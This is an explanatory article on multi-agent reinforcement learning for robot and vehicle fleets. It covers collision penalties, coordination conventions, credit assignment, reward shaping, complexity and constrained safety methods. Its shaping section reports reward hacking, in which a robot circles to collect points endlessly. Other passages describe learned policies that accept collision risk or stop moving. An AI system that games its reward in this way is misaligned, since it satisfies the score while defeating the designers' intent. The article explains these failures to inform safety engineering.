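# Reward-based learning in groups of robots, drones and vehicles, and its effect on safety

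## How groups of robots learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning programs a machine by trial and error. Engineers write a scoring rule rather than instructions for each situation, let the robot (or, far more often, a simulated copy of it) act, and adjust its behaviour to raise its score. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, applies the same idea to several machines that learn in the same environment, such as warehouse robots that share aisles, drones that fly in formation or cars that merge onto a motorway. Whether a group with a high score also avoids collisions depends on what the score measures, what each robot can detect and what other safeguards the engineers add.

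### One robot and its score

An agent is one robot, drone, vehicle or controller that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. For example, a delivery robot in a corridor might observe a laser scan and the direction of the door it has to reach, then choose a speed and a turn. After each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. If the designers give +10 for arrival, −1 for every second and −100 for a collision, the rewards for a four-second trip to the door are −1, −1, −1 and −1 + 10 = 9. Their sum, 6, is called the return.

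Designers usually give later rewards slightly less weight by multiplying a reward that comes *t* steps from the start by γ^t, where γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the same trip has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9, or about 3.85. A policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal of training as the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the highest average over all possible chance outcomes.

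That average matters for safety. In the same example without the discount, the robot might also have a short cut round a blind corner that takes only two seconds. A clean trip by that route earns 8, and a trip that ends in a collision in the final second earns −102. If one trip in a hundred ends that way, the average is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 102 = 6.9, which is better than the 6 points of the safe route. Training that works exactly as intended will therefore settle on the blind corner as long as the collision rate is below about 1.8%. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers that threshold to about 0.2% but does not remove it.

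### Several robots in one game

Put a second delivery robot into the corridor, and the return of each depends on what the other does. The older mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has room for only one agent that adapts. Any others count as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a wider model from game theory in which several agents adapt at once, and worked it out for two agents with exactly opposed goals. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for robot teams, the game has these parts:

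| Symbol | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| N | The number of agents | Two delivery robots |
| S | The set of states, each a full description of the situation | Positions and speeds of both robots |
| A = A₁ × … × A_N | The joint actions, one action from each agent | Robot 1 brakes while robot 2 turns left |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | The probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′ | How far a braking robot slides |
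| R₁, …, R_N | The reward functions, one for each agent | +10, −1 and −100, as above |
| O₁, …, O_N | The observation functions, which fix what each agent senses | Each robot's own laser scan |
| ρ | The probabilities of the starting states | Where the robots begin |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

At each step, every agent receives an observation, and all agents act at the same time. Their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state and every agent's reward. A robot can therefore repeat an action and get a worse result because its neighbour's behaviour has changed. This happens constantly during training, since all the neighbours are learning too. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees that learning will converge, which hold for a single agent in a stable environment, no longer apply here.

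The observation functions introduce the other large difficulty, partial observability. A forward-facing camera can't show what is behind the robot, and a shelf can hide another robot. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers the case in which all agents share one reward but each sees only part of the state, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). An agent in this setting generally needs a memory of what it has seen and done, because a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Memory greatly increases the number of possible policies. Suppose each of two robots has two possible observations and two possible actions. Over five steps each can meet 31 different observation histories, which by Amato's counting gives it 2³¹ (about two billion)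 possible policies, and gives the pair about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Practical training methods never search all of these, but gradually improve one policy until it is good enough.

### Team rewards and individual rewards

Designers can reward each robot separately or give every robot in the team the same reward at each step, so that r₁ = r₂ = … = r_N. With individual rewards, each robot gains points for its own arrival and loses points for its own delay.

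The difference matters when the two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for only one. Under individual rewards, the robot that waits avoids its own collision penalty but loses a point a second and gets nothing for the other's arrival. Under a team reward, it also earns points when the other arrives, so it can score higher by waiting. However, a team score does not show whose action raised or lowered it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but Wang and colleagues warn that they can produce selfish behaviour. In multi-robot path planning, for example, each robot typically earns points for reaching its own target, while the operator judges the fleet on how many robots arrive per unit of time.

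Two early reinforcement learning experiments gave different results on whether sharing rewards helps. Matarić (1997) had four mobile robots collect pucks and learn when to give way to one another. Giving way earns a robot no reward directly, so the robots broadcast their rewards by radio to others nearby, and a robot that yielded received a share of what the other earned by going ahead. In over 90% of the trials, all four learned to yield and to pass on the location of pucks, after 20 to 25 minutes on average. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to sort coloured objects into matching bins, and compared rewarding only the robot that made a delivery with rewarding every robot whenever any of them made one. The team-wide reward gave the worst results. Individual reward did about as well as a third scheme, which also rewarded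 robots for intermediate steps such as picking up an object.

The disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. Sorting objects needs little help from other robots, so sharing the reward mostly adds noise. Yielding benefits only others, so without a shared reward there is hardly anything to learn from.

### From the 1990s to deep learning

These robots learned only when to switch between behaviours that programmers had already written, such as wandering, grasping and returning home. Balch's policy was a table that picked one of six behaviours for each combination of nine yes-or-no facts, for example whether a red object was in view. All six behaviours included avoiding obstacles and other robots, so the robots did not learn from rewards to avoid each other. Balch left out a penalty for interference, reasoning that the behaviours handled it.

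Small tables made it possible to learn on real machines. In Matarić's other experiment, two six-legged robots had to push a box towards a light, and the box was too large for either to push alone. Each robot could feel the box and sense the direction of the light, but not its partner. The robots pooled their sensor readings by radio and took turns choosing actions for both. They learned to deliver the box in over 85% of trials, in 7.3 minutes on average. Such successes were still rare, and Matarić (1996) noted in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* that work on physical robots had been slow to repeat the encouraging results from simulation.

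Neural networks later replaced the tables, which let policies use raw or nearly raw sensor data. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this work back to the deep Q-network, a 2013 method that combined a neural network with a learned score for each action and did well at Atari video games. In 2017, Tampuu and colleagues extended it to groups by giving each agent its own network. This worked for simple tasks, but training was hard to stabilize on complex ones because each agent's surroundings kept changing and the agents could not tell whose actions had earned the reward. Most later methods address these problems by training with more information than the robots themselves will ever have.

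### Training with the whole picture, acting on a part of it

In the most centralized design, a single controller receives all observations and chooses all actions, both during and after training. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots (ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million), and the controller needs fast, reliable communication with the entire fleet. At the other extreme, each robot learns and acts alone.

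Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lies between these. During training, the software may use the full state, the actions of all agents and anything else a simulator can supply. Afterwards, each robot runs its policy on its own observations and any messages the design allows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes CTDE as the dominant arrangement for cooperative teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, gives the same assessment and lists robot swarms, autonomous vehicles and groups of drones among the uses. The survey also lists a drawback: training requires central infrastructure, which may be impossible where privacy rules or distance keep the data apart.

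The extra information usually goes to a critic, a second neural network that estimates the return the team can expect from a given state. Engineers use the critic to train the policy but do not deploy it. During training, the critic may receive the position of a robot hidden behind a shelf, but a robot in the warehouse lacks that information and has to rely on whatever caution its policy learned for places where something might be hidden.

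### One training round of MAPPO

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is a widely used CTDE method, and several experiments with robots and vehicles have used it. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) set out the multi-agent form in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. MAPPO has two networks, a policy and a critic. Identical robots normally share one policy network and behave differently only because their observations differ.

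Each round of training starts by running every robot through a batch of simulated episodes under the current policy, while the software records the states, observations, actions and rewards. For each observation, the policy gives a probability for each action, such as 40% for "wait" and 60% for "go", and the robot picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Without this randomness, the robots would never discover that an unlikely action was the better one. Random actions also sometimes make robots drive into each other, which is a good reason to train in simulation.

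The software then estimates how much better each action turned out than expected. Suppose the critic put the team's future return at 6 just before one robot waited at the doorway. The team received −1 for that second, and the critic values the new situation, with the doorway clear, at 8.5. Ignoring the discount, the surprise is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = −1 + 8.5 − 6 = 1.5,

where V is the critic's estimate, s the state before and s′ the state after. MAPPO adds up such surprises over the following steps, with shrinking weights, and the total is the advantage of the action. A positive advantage means that the action should become more likely. The estimate is rough. With a team reward, all the robots receive much the same advantage for that moment, including any that did nothing useful.

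Next the policy changes, by a limited amount. For each recorded action, let *q* be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training raises the average of

min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage and "clip" holds *q* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and the robot that waited with probability 0.40. Since A is positive, the objective improves as that probability rises, until it reaches 0.48. Beyond that point there is nothing more to gain. Had the advantage been negative, the gain would have stopped at 0.32. The "min" makes the limit one-sided, so that a change in the wrong direction still counts at its full cost. None of this is a hard wall, because the same network handles all situations, and a change made for the sake of one can push the probabilities in another further than intended. But it helps a great deal. Schulman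 and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With ε = 0.2 the average was 0.82. With no limit at all it was −0.39, mainly because training on one of the tasks ended far below the random starting point.

The software also uses the same recorded batch to correct the critic, moving its estimates towards the returns the robots obtained. It goes over the batch several times. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 passes for difficult tasks and an ε below 0.2, since performance fell when they reused data more heavily. They suspect the cause is specific to groups, where a large change in all policies at once leaves what each agent has learned about the others out of date.

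Then the software discards the batch and collects a new one with the changed policy. In the StarCraft combat scenarios that Yu and colleagues used, training ran for up to 10 million steps. MAPPO limits how much the policy changes from one round to the next, but not a robot's speed or how close it comes to a person. To limit those, engineers need something else, such as a safety filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

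Two other families of methods are common. In independent learning, each agent trains only on its own observations and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Value decomposition, which includes the methods VDN and QMIX, learns a score for every action of every agent and combines these scores into an estimate of the team's return. VDN adds the scores, while QMIX uses a more flexible increasing function. Combining them in these ways lets each agent pick its own highest-scoring action after training.

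It is unclear whether the central critic is worth having. Yu and colleagues also tested an independent version of PPO, and in most StarCraft scenarios it did about as well as MAPPO. In the card game Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, the two methods did equally well with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and independent PPO averaged 20.75. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared the designs in theory and experiment and concluded that a central critic is not strictly better. Yu and colleagues ran all of their tests in games or in a flat world of simulated particles, with few possible actions and mostly identical agents. A vehicle differs from these agents because it steers and brakes over a continuous range, and Yu and colleagues list continuous actions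 as future work.

### Planned and hand-written coordination

Robots can coordinate without learning. A central planner can compute routes for the whole fleet so that no two robots occupy the same spot at the same time. Engineers can also write rules for each robot to follow, such as yielding to the robot on the right. Many working fleets use one of these methods. Engineers can read a written rule, argue about it and sometimes prove things about it, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

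The case for learning rests mostly on scale and flexibility. Matarić accepted that top-down control is the best guarantee of coherent group behaviour, but a central controller must hold current information about every robot, optimise over all their possible situations and send out commands in time. The computation and radio traffic grow too fast as robots join. Wang and colleagues argue that hand-written controllers depend on the designer's intuition and knowledge of the particular task, and struggle to keep up as teams grow. However, the best learned teams in Balch's experiments only matched the best hand-written team. The task was simple and the methods are now old, but the result is still a reason to compare learned controllers with good hand-written ones.

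Robots that learn as a group can also acquire habits that work only with their training partners. Two robots that always pass on the left will avoid each other successfully until they meet one that learned to pass on the right. A written rule can have the same defect, but people can look it up. Many designs, including Balch's, use a learned policy to decide what the robots do and written code to keep them apart.

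### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the safety of such groups comes from several kinds of work, each of which can answer only some questions. Theory can show what a given reward is able to teach, or that no method could succeed under certain conditions, for robots that fit its assumptions. A proof of collision avoidance covers every situation in its mathematical model, including untested ones, but does not show that the model is accurate. Simulations can run millions of encounters, including crashes, but only with the physics and behaviour that programmers put in. Laboratory experiments add real motors, sensors and delays, usually for a handful of robots over a short time. Trials on public roads add real traffic, though serious crashes are so rare that a short trial without one proves little. Studies with people can show how pedestrians, drivers or co-workers respond to a robot group, at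 least while they know they are being observed. Fault tests measure what happens when a robot fails or a message is lost, but only for the faults that the testers thought of. The records of working fleets come closest to measuring actual harm over long periods, but they mix the effect of the coordination method with the effects of the hardware, the human supervisors and the site's rules, and an operator may not disclose whether any of the coordination was learned.

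## What theory says a reward can teach a team

### A collision penalty is a price

As the blind-corner example showed, training can settle on a risky route if collisions there are rare enough, but a large fleet can still have many of them. Suppose the reward adds 2 points for the time a short cut saves and subtracts 100 points for a collision. If *p* is the probability of a collision, the short cut gains 2 − 100*p* points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 2%. If *p* is 1%, a fleet that takes the short cut 10,000 times a day would have about 100 collisions a day, even though its training had worked correctly.

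If a short cut gains *g* points and a collision loses *C* points, taking it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of collision is below *g*/*C*. Anyone who chooses a penalty therefore also chooses a tolerable collision rate, usually without working it out. For a gain of 2 points, the penalty would have to exceed 2 million points to make the short cut unattractive at one collision in a million crossings.

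Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this calculation for reward functions that other researchers had published for self-driving cars. Nine papers gave enough detail to compare three cases: a car that reaches its destination, a car that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash halfway earned a higher return than staying parked. Knox and colleagues also solved

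G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes),

where G is the return and *p* is now the share of trips that must succeed before driving is worth as much as staying parked. With 0 points for a parked car, 10 for an arrival and −100 for a crash, *p* is 100/110, so a car may crash once for every ten successful trips. They converted the results into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident figures. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still have favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

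### Raising the price

A much larger crash penalty is the obvious remedy, but it can teach a robot not to move. Suppose a completed trip scores 6 points and a robot that never leaves its bay scores 0. With a penalty of 100, driving has a higher expected return than staying put as long as the robot crashes on fewer than 5.7% of its trips. With a penalty of 10,000, the limit is 0.06%. A robot at the start of training acts almost at random and crashes far more often than that, so the best policy it can find is to stay in its bay, where it never collects the experience it needs to drive better. On a site so crowded that even a skilled robot would crash once in a thousand trips, staying put has the highest return under the 10,000-point penalty.

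Experiments on single robots trained by reinforcement learning show that a collision penalty can reduce collisions, fail to prevent them, or stop the robot from doing its task. In *The One RING* (2024), which trained one navigation policy for robots of many shapes, a small penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot arm with a penalty of 20 never learned to avoid an obstacle in 15,000 episodes, because its best strategy was to rush to the target and sometimes hit the obstacle. A penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but also discouraged the arm from exploring. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot that had to press a button learned not to touch it at all when collision penalties were greatly increased, and its returns fell to nearly zero. A second training method, which started from motions that already earned a high reward, solved the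 task under the same penalties, so a better policy existed and the first method had failed to find it.

Knox and colleagues suggest a similar solution: start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In practice, designers often keep the penalty small instead. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) trained a group of agents with a collision term of −3, multiplied by a weight of 0.05, so the agents lost only 0.15 points when two of them occupied the same place. The weight was this low because larger values had made training unstable.

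Rare accidents also make the average return hard to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a manoeuvre that scores between −1 and 1 unless it ends in an accident, which has a very small probability *p*. For accidents to weigh heavily in the average, the penalty *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*, but the variance of the return then grows with *pr*². If the accident probability is one in a million and the penalty is 10 million, accidents lower the average return by 10 points, while the standard deviation is about 10,000 points. The average over *n* episodes has an error of roughly 10,000/√*n*, so it takes about 100 million episodes to estimate the return to within one point. Nearly all batches of training data contain no accident and so carry no information about the penalty, and the rare batch that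 does contain one can change the policy sharply in the wrong direction. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in safety training, where crashes and near misses provide most of the useful information but make up a tiny part of the data.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the reward. In their design, a learned policy sets the car's goal, such as overtaking or giving way, and a planner that does not learn computes the path under hard constraints. Constrained learning limits expected collisions instead of penalizing them in the reward, but it still controls only the average number of collisions.

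The distance at which the penalty begins also matters. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. If the arm loses points only on contact, it avoids the collision penalty whether it misses a pillar by a millimetre or by ten centimetres, and the time penalty favours the closer path. The arm learned to pass at an average distance of 9.6 mm. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm without retraining, the arm reached its goal without a collision in only 9.5% of attempts.

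| Reward used in training | Average clearance from the original pillars | Success without collision, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2, plus a cost for coming within 80 mm | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

Penalizing proximity made paths about 19% longer, and the arm still hit the widest pillars in 5.3% of attempts. Hao tested a single simulated arm, but the reasoning should also apply to any team whose robots lose points only when they touch.

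### Two conventions for one doorway

With several robots, even a reward with a sensible penalty for collisions can fail to determine what each robot should do. Suppose the two delivery robots from before reach their narrow doorway at the same moment, from opposite sides. They share a reward, so each cell of the table shows the points both receive.

| | Right robot goes | Right robot waits |
|---|---|---|
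| **Left robot goes** | −100 | +2 |
| **Left robot waits** | +2 | 0 |

There are two ways to score +2: the left robot always goes first, or the right robot always does. Both are Nash equilibria, which *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (Gronauer and Diepold, 2021) defines as sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The two conventions earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to choose one over the other.

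Let *q* be the probability that the other robot goes. A robot that goes earns −100*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 102*q* on average, and a robot that waits earns 2*q*. Going earns more only if 2 − 102*q* > 2*q*, so *q* must be below 2/104, or about 1.9%. A robot should therefore go only when the probability that the other will wait is above about 98%.

This causes trouble for robots that share one policy network, as identical robots normally do. If both also receive the same observation, they go with the same probability *q*, and the team's average reward is 4*q*(1 − *q*) − 100*q*². The best value of *q* is again 1/52, about 1.9%, so the robots wait almost all the time and earn 0.04 points on average instead of 2. To do better, they need an input that differs between them, such as an identity number or a sensor reading that shows which side of the door each robot is on.

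Suppose the robots can tell the sides apart, and engineers train the system twice from different random starting points. In run A, the left robot learns to go and the right robot learns to wait. In run B, they learn the reverse. Both runs end with a perfect score of +2 and no collisions. If a left robot from run A meets a right robot from run B, both go and they collide. If a left robot from run B meets a right robot from run A, both wait and neither gets through. If each run is equally likely to settle on either convention, robots from separate runs collide in a quarter of such meetings, get stuck in another quarter, and average −24 points. Testing each run separately would not reveal this problem, because every robot would have a partner from its own run. An operator could create mixed pairs by updating half a fleet.

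*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies the error behind this. A game with a shared reward looks like a one-agent problem in which the "action" is the joint action of the whole team. That is correct for a central controller. For robots that decide separately, the one-agent version gives the right value for the best outcome but loses the information about which of several equally good joint actions each robot will try to carry out. Engineers can supply that information with a written priority rule, a message before entry or training against partners from many runs. A robot's convention can clash with people's habits in the same way.

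### Learning while the others learn

A convention has to emerge while both robots are still changing their behaviour. For the left robot, the probability of the next state depends on what the right robot is likely to do:

T_left(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_right(b | s) · T(s, (a, b), s′).

T describes the physics of the corridor, *a* and *b* are the two robots' actions, and π_right is the right robot's policy. T stays the same throughout training, but π_right and T_left change after every round of learning. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

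In the doorway example, the robots' policies can oscillate. Suppose each robot currently goes with a probability of 1%. Going then earns 0.98 points on average and waiting earns 0.02, so both learn to go more often. When both have reached 10%, going earns −8.2 points on average and waiting earns 0.2, so both learn to hold back. Each robot responds correctly to its experience, but that experience is out of date by the time it responds. Wang and colleagues describe such oscillation as a typical result. They add that non-stationarity harms every algorithm that learns from stored experience, because the old records show how the neighbours used to behave. MAPPO limits this problem by discarding each batch of data after use.

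The single-agent convergence guarantees fail here because they need fixed transition probabilities. According to Garrido-Merchán, treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only when their behaviour is fixed, which it isn't while they are learning. In "uncoupled" learning, each agent adjusts its behaviour without knowing the others' rewards. Impossibility results in game theory show that no standard rule of this kind reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

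Training can still work if the robots share a reward and take turns, so that one learns while the others keep their policies fixed. Each change then raises the whole team's return, so with a finite number of possible policies, the process can't cycle and must stop at an equilibrium. At the doorway, if both robots start by waiting, the first to learn discovers that going earns 2 points, and the second then does best to keep waiting. However, taking turns is slow for a large fleet, and the team can stop at a poor equilibrium. For example, two robots that use the slower of two aisles may stay there permanently if neither gains by switching alone.

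Many engineers also stop all learning before they deploy the robots. Each robot's neighbours then have fixed policies, so the non-stationarity ends until someone installs an update. But a fixed policy can still be bad, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training had reached a good equilibrium when it stopped.

### Working out who contributed

Each robot also has to learn from a shared reward which of its own actions helped. Suppose three robots survey a building and earn one point for each distinct zone they cover. Robots 1 and 2 are in zone A and robot 3 is in zone B, so the team score is 2. If every robot receives 2 points, robots 1 and 2 each get as much credit as robot 3, which covers its zone alone. Wang and colleagues note that such shared scores are noisiest early in training, when many robots try random actions at once.

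David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed to reward each robot with the difference it makes. The difference reward of robot *i* is

Dᵢ = G(all robots) − G(all robots except *i*),

where G is the team score.

| Robot | Zone | Team score without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1 |

If robot 2 moves to the empty zone C, the team score rises from 2 to 3 and robot 2's own reward rises from 0 to 1. The two increases are equal because the subtracted term leaves robot *i* out, so nothing robot *i* does can change it. Any action that raises the robot's own reward therefore raises the team score by the same amount, as long as the other robots do the same as before. But if robots 1 and 2 both move to zone C at once, zone A is left empty and the score stays at 2.

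Difference rewards handle collisions reasonably but imperfectly. If a crash between robots 1 and 2 takes 100 points off the team score, each of them loses 100 points, because removing either one would remove the crash, and robot 3 loses nothing. But a parked robot that another robot rams also loses 100 points, because the calculation measures whether a robot was necessary for the crash, not whether it was careless. Difference rewards can also undervalue backup. Robots 1 and 2 each earn nothing in zone A, although the zone would be empty if both left. If the operator wants a spare robot there in case one breaks down, the team score has to include points for that, or training will tend to send the spare elsewhere.

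Another way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which Garrido-Merchán matches with credit assignment. Each robot's share is the average amount it adds to the team score across all the orders in which the robots could have joined the team. Robots 1 and 2 each reach zone A first in half of these orders, so they get half a point each, and robot 3 gets one point. Unlike the difference rewards, these shares add up to the team score of 2. However, the Shapley value takes a lot of computation for larger teams, because 20 robots can form more than a million subteams.

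Both methods need to know what the team would have scored with one robot missing. A simulator can often provide that score, but real robots can't easily repeat the same situation with one left out. Value decomposition methods such as VDN instead learn from experience approximately how to split the team's score among the robots. VDN treats the team's value as a simple sum of the robots' individual values, which Zhou and colleagues consider suitable only for small-scale problems.

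### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

Credit assignment is also difficult over time. A robot that receives points only at the door has to reach the door by chance before it can learn anything, so designers add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping can lead to reward hacking. If a robot earns a point for every metre it moves towards the door and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn points for ever by going in circles.

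Potential-based shaping removes that loophole. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*. Let the potential be minus the distance to the door in metres, and ignore the discount by setting γ to 1. A step from 5 m to 4 m earns −4 + 5 = 1 point, and the step back costs 1 point. Over a complete trip from 5 m away, all the intermediate terms cancel and the robot collects exactly 5 extra points by any route. An addition that is the same for every policy cannot change which policy is best.

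For this to work, every state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero, including a crash. A robot that crashes 3 m from the door therefore gets 3 shaping points at that moment. Without these seemingly absurd points, the crash would reduce the robot's total reward by 3 points more than the designer's penalty. The designer may want the extra deterrent, but should write it into the reward explicitly so that others can check it.

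With several robots, there is usually no single best policy to preserve. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each robot has its own potential. They also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form may change the equilibria of some game. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for credit assignment, relies on this kind of result. It shapes the reward with a potential based on estimates of each agent's contribution, so errors in the estimates do not change the equilibria.

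Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves bad equilibria along with good ones. Both doorway conventions survive, and shaping may make either more likely, because it changes what the robots try first. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can improve or worsen actual performance. Shaping also leaves the penalty for a collision unchanged, so a short cut that was worth the risk before is still worth it. Hao's penalty for proximity is not potential-based. It was meant to make a different path the best one, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

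Designers often fail to distinguish shaping from the true reward. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none made this distinction or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

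### How hard it is to find the best team policy

Even with a perfect reward, finding the policy that earns the most can be hard. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) determined how hard this is in the worst case. They asked whether a team can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps, given a complete model of the problem.

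| Who decides, and on what information | Complexity class | Time for an exact answer in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that observes the full state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent that observes part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential, with known methods |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete | Most likely doubly exponential |

NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means as hard as anything in that class. It is certain that no polynomial-time method exists for the third row. In the earlier example with two observations and two actions, doubly exponential growth raises the number of possible policies for one robot from about two billion at five steps to about 10³⁰⁸ at ten.

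The proof uses a puzzle that resembles a much larger version of the doorway problem. Two agents each receive one position on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. Neighbouring tiles must match. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Robots that cannot tell what their partners see likewise need a convention for every situation they could face.

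Some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studied teams in which no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations, and found polynomial-time methods for some tasks with a definite goal. This excludes robots that can block each other's way. Communication did not improve the worst case in any class the paper studied. But if all robots always have exactly the same information, the team is equivalent to a single controller and falls under one of the first two rows.

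The theorem rules out a fast general method that always finds the best team policy. It concerns exact solutions to the hardest problems, and a particular warehouse may be nowhere near that hard. It leaves open whether training can find a good policy in reasonable time, which it often does. The theorem also does not make safety itself hard to achieve, since robots will not collide with each other if they all stand still. Training usually does not show how much better the team could have done, and engineers have to establish by other means how often its robots will collide.

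## Proofs of collision avoidance and what they assume

To prove that robots will not collide, engineers first need an exact definition of safety. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition, that a group is safe if it never leaves the safe set after starting there. For collisions between robots, the safe set contains every state in which each pair is farther apart than some minimum distance. A robot can't meet this requirement on its own. Two cars can each cross a junction in a way that would be safe on an empty road, and still hit each other because neither had detected the other.

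The weakest guarantees limit the average number of collisions. Stronger methods check every action before a robot carries it out, and the strongest also ensure that a safe action will exist at the next check.

### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives collisions a score of their own. Besides the team's reward, each agent receives a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, write the problem as

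maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢₜ) ] ≤ cᵢ for every agent *i*,

where R is the shared reward, Cᵢ the cost to agent *i*, cᵢ the limit on that cost and E the expected value. The limit sets the tolerated collision rate directly, whereas a penalty sets it only indirectly.

Gu and colleagues offer two ways to train such a team. In the first, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), the agents update their policies one after another, and each takes account of the updates before its own. An agent looks for the largest estimated gain in team return among policies that keep its estimated cost within the limit and differ little from its old policy. The guarantee rests on a bound:

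new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change in cost + ν × (total change in all agents' policies).

The last term covers the error in the estimate. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, to measure how much each policy changes in the state where it changes most. Gu and colleagues use this bound to prove that the team's return never falls from one round to the next and that every policy meets every cost limit. This includes the first policy, so training has to start from one that already meets the limits.

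The factor ν equals 4γ·A/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest amount by which a single action can shift the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. A team whose cost is 0.01 below its limit could then rely on the bound only if the policy changes added up to less than about 0.00000025, and a neural network would hardly learn from changes that small. Practical versions therefore take larger steps and estimate the terms from samples. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which uses MACPO as a baseline, notes that these approximations remove any guarantee for individual trajectories. When no update meets the limits, MACPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

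The second method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, maximises

return − λ × (average cost − limit).

Training raises the weight λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, but never below zero. In effect, the software searches for a collision penalty just high enough to meet the limit. This method needs less computation than MACPO, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

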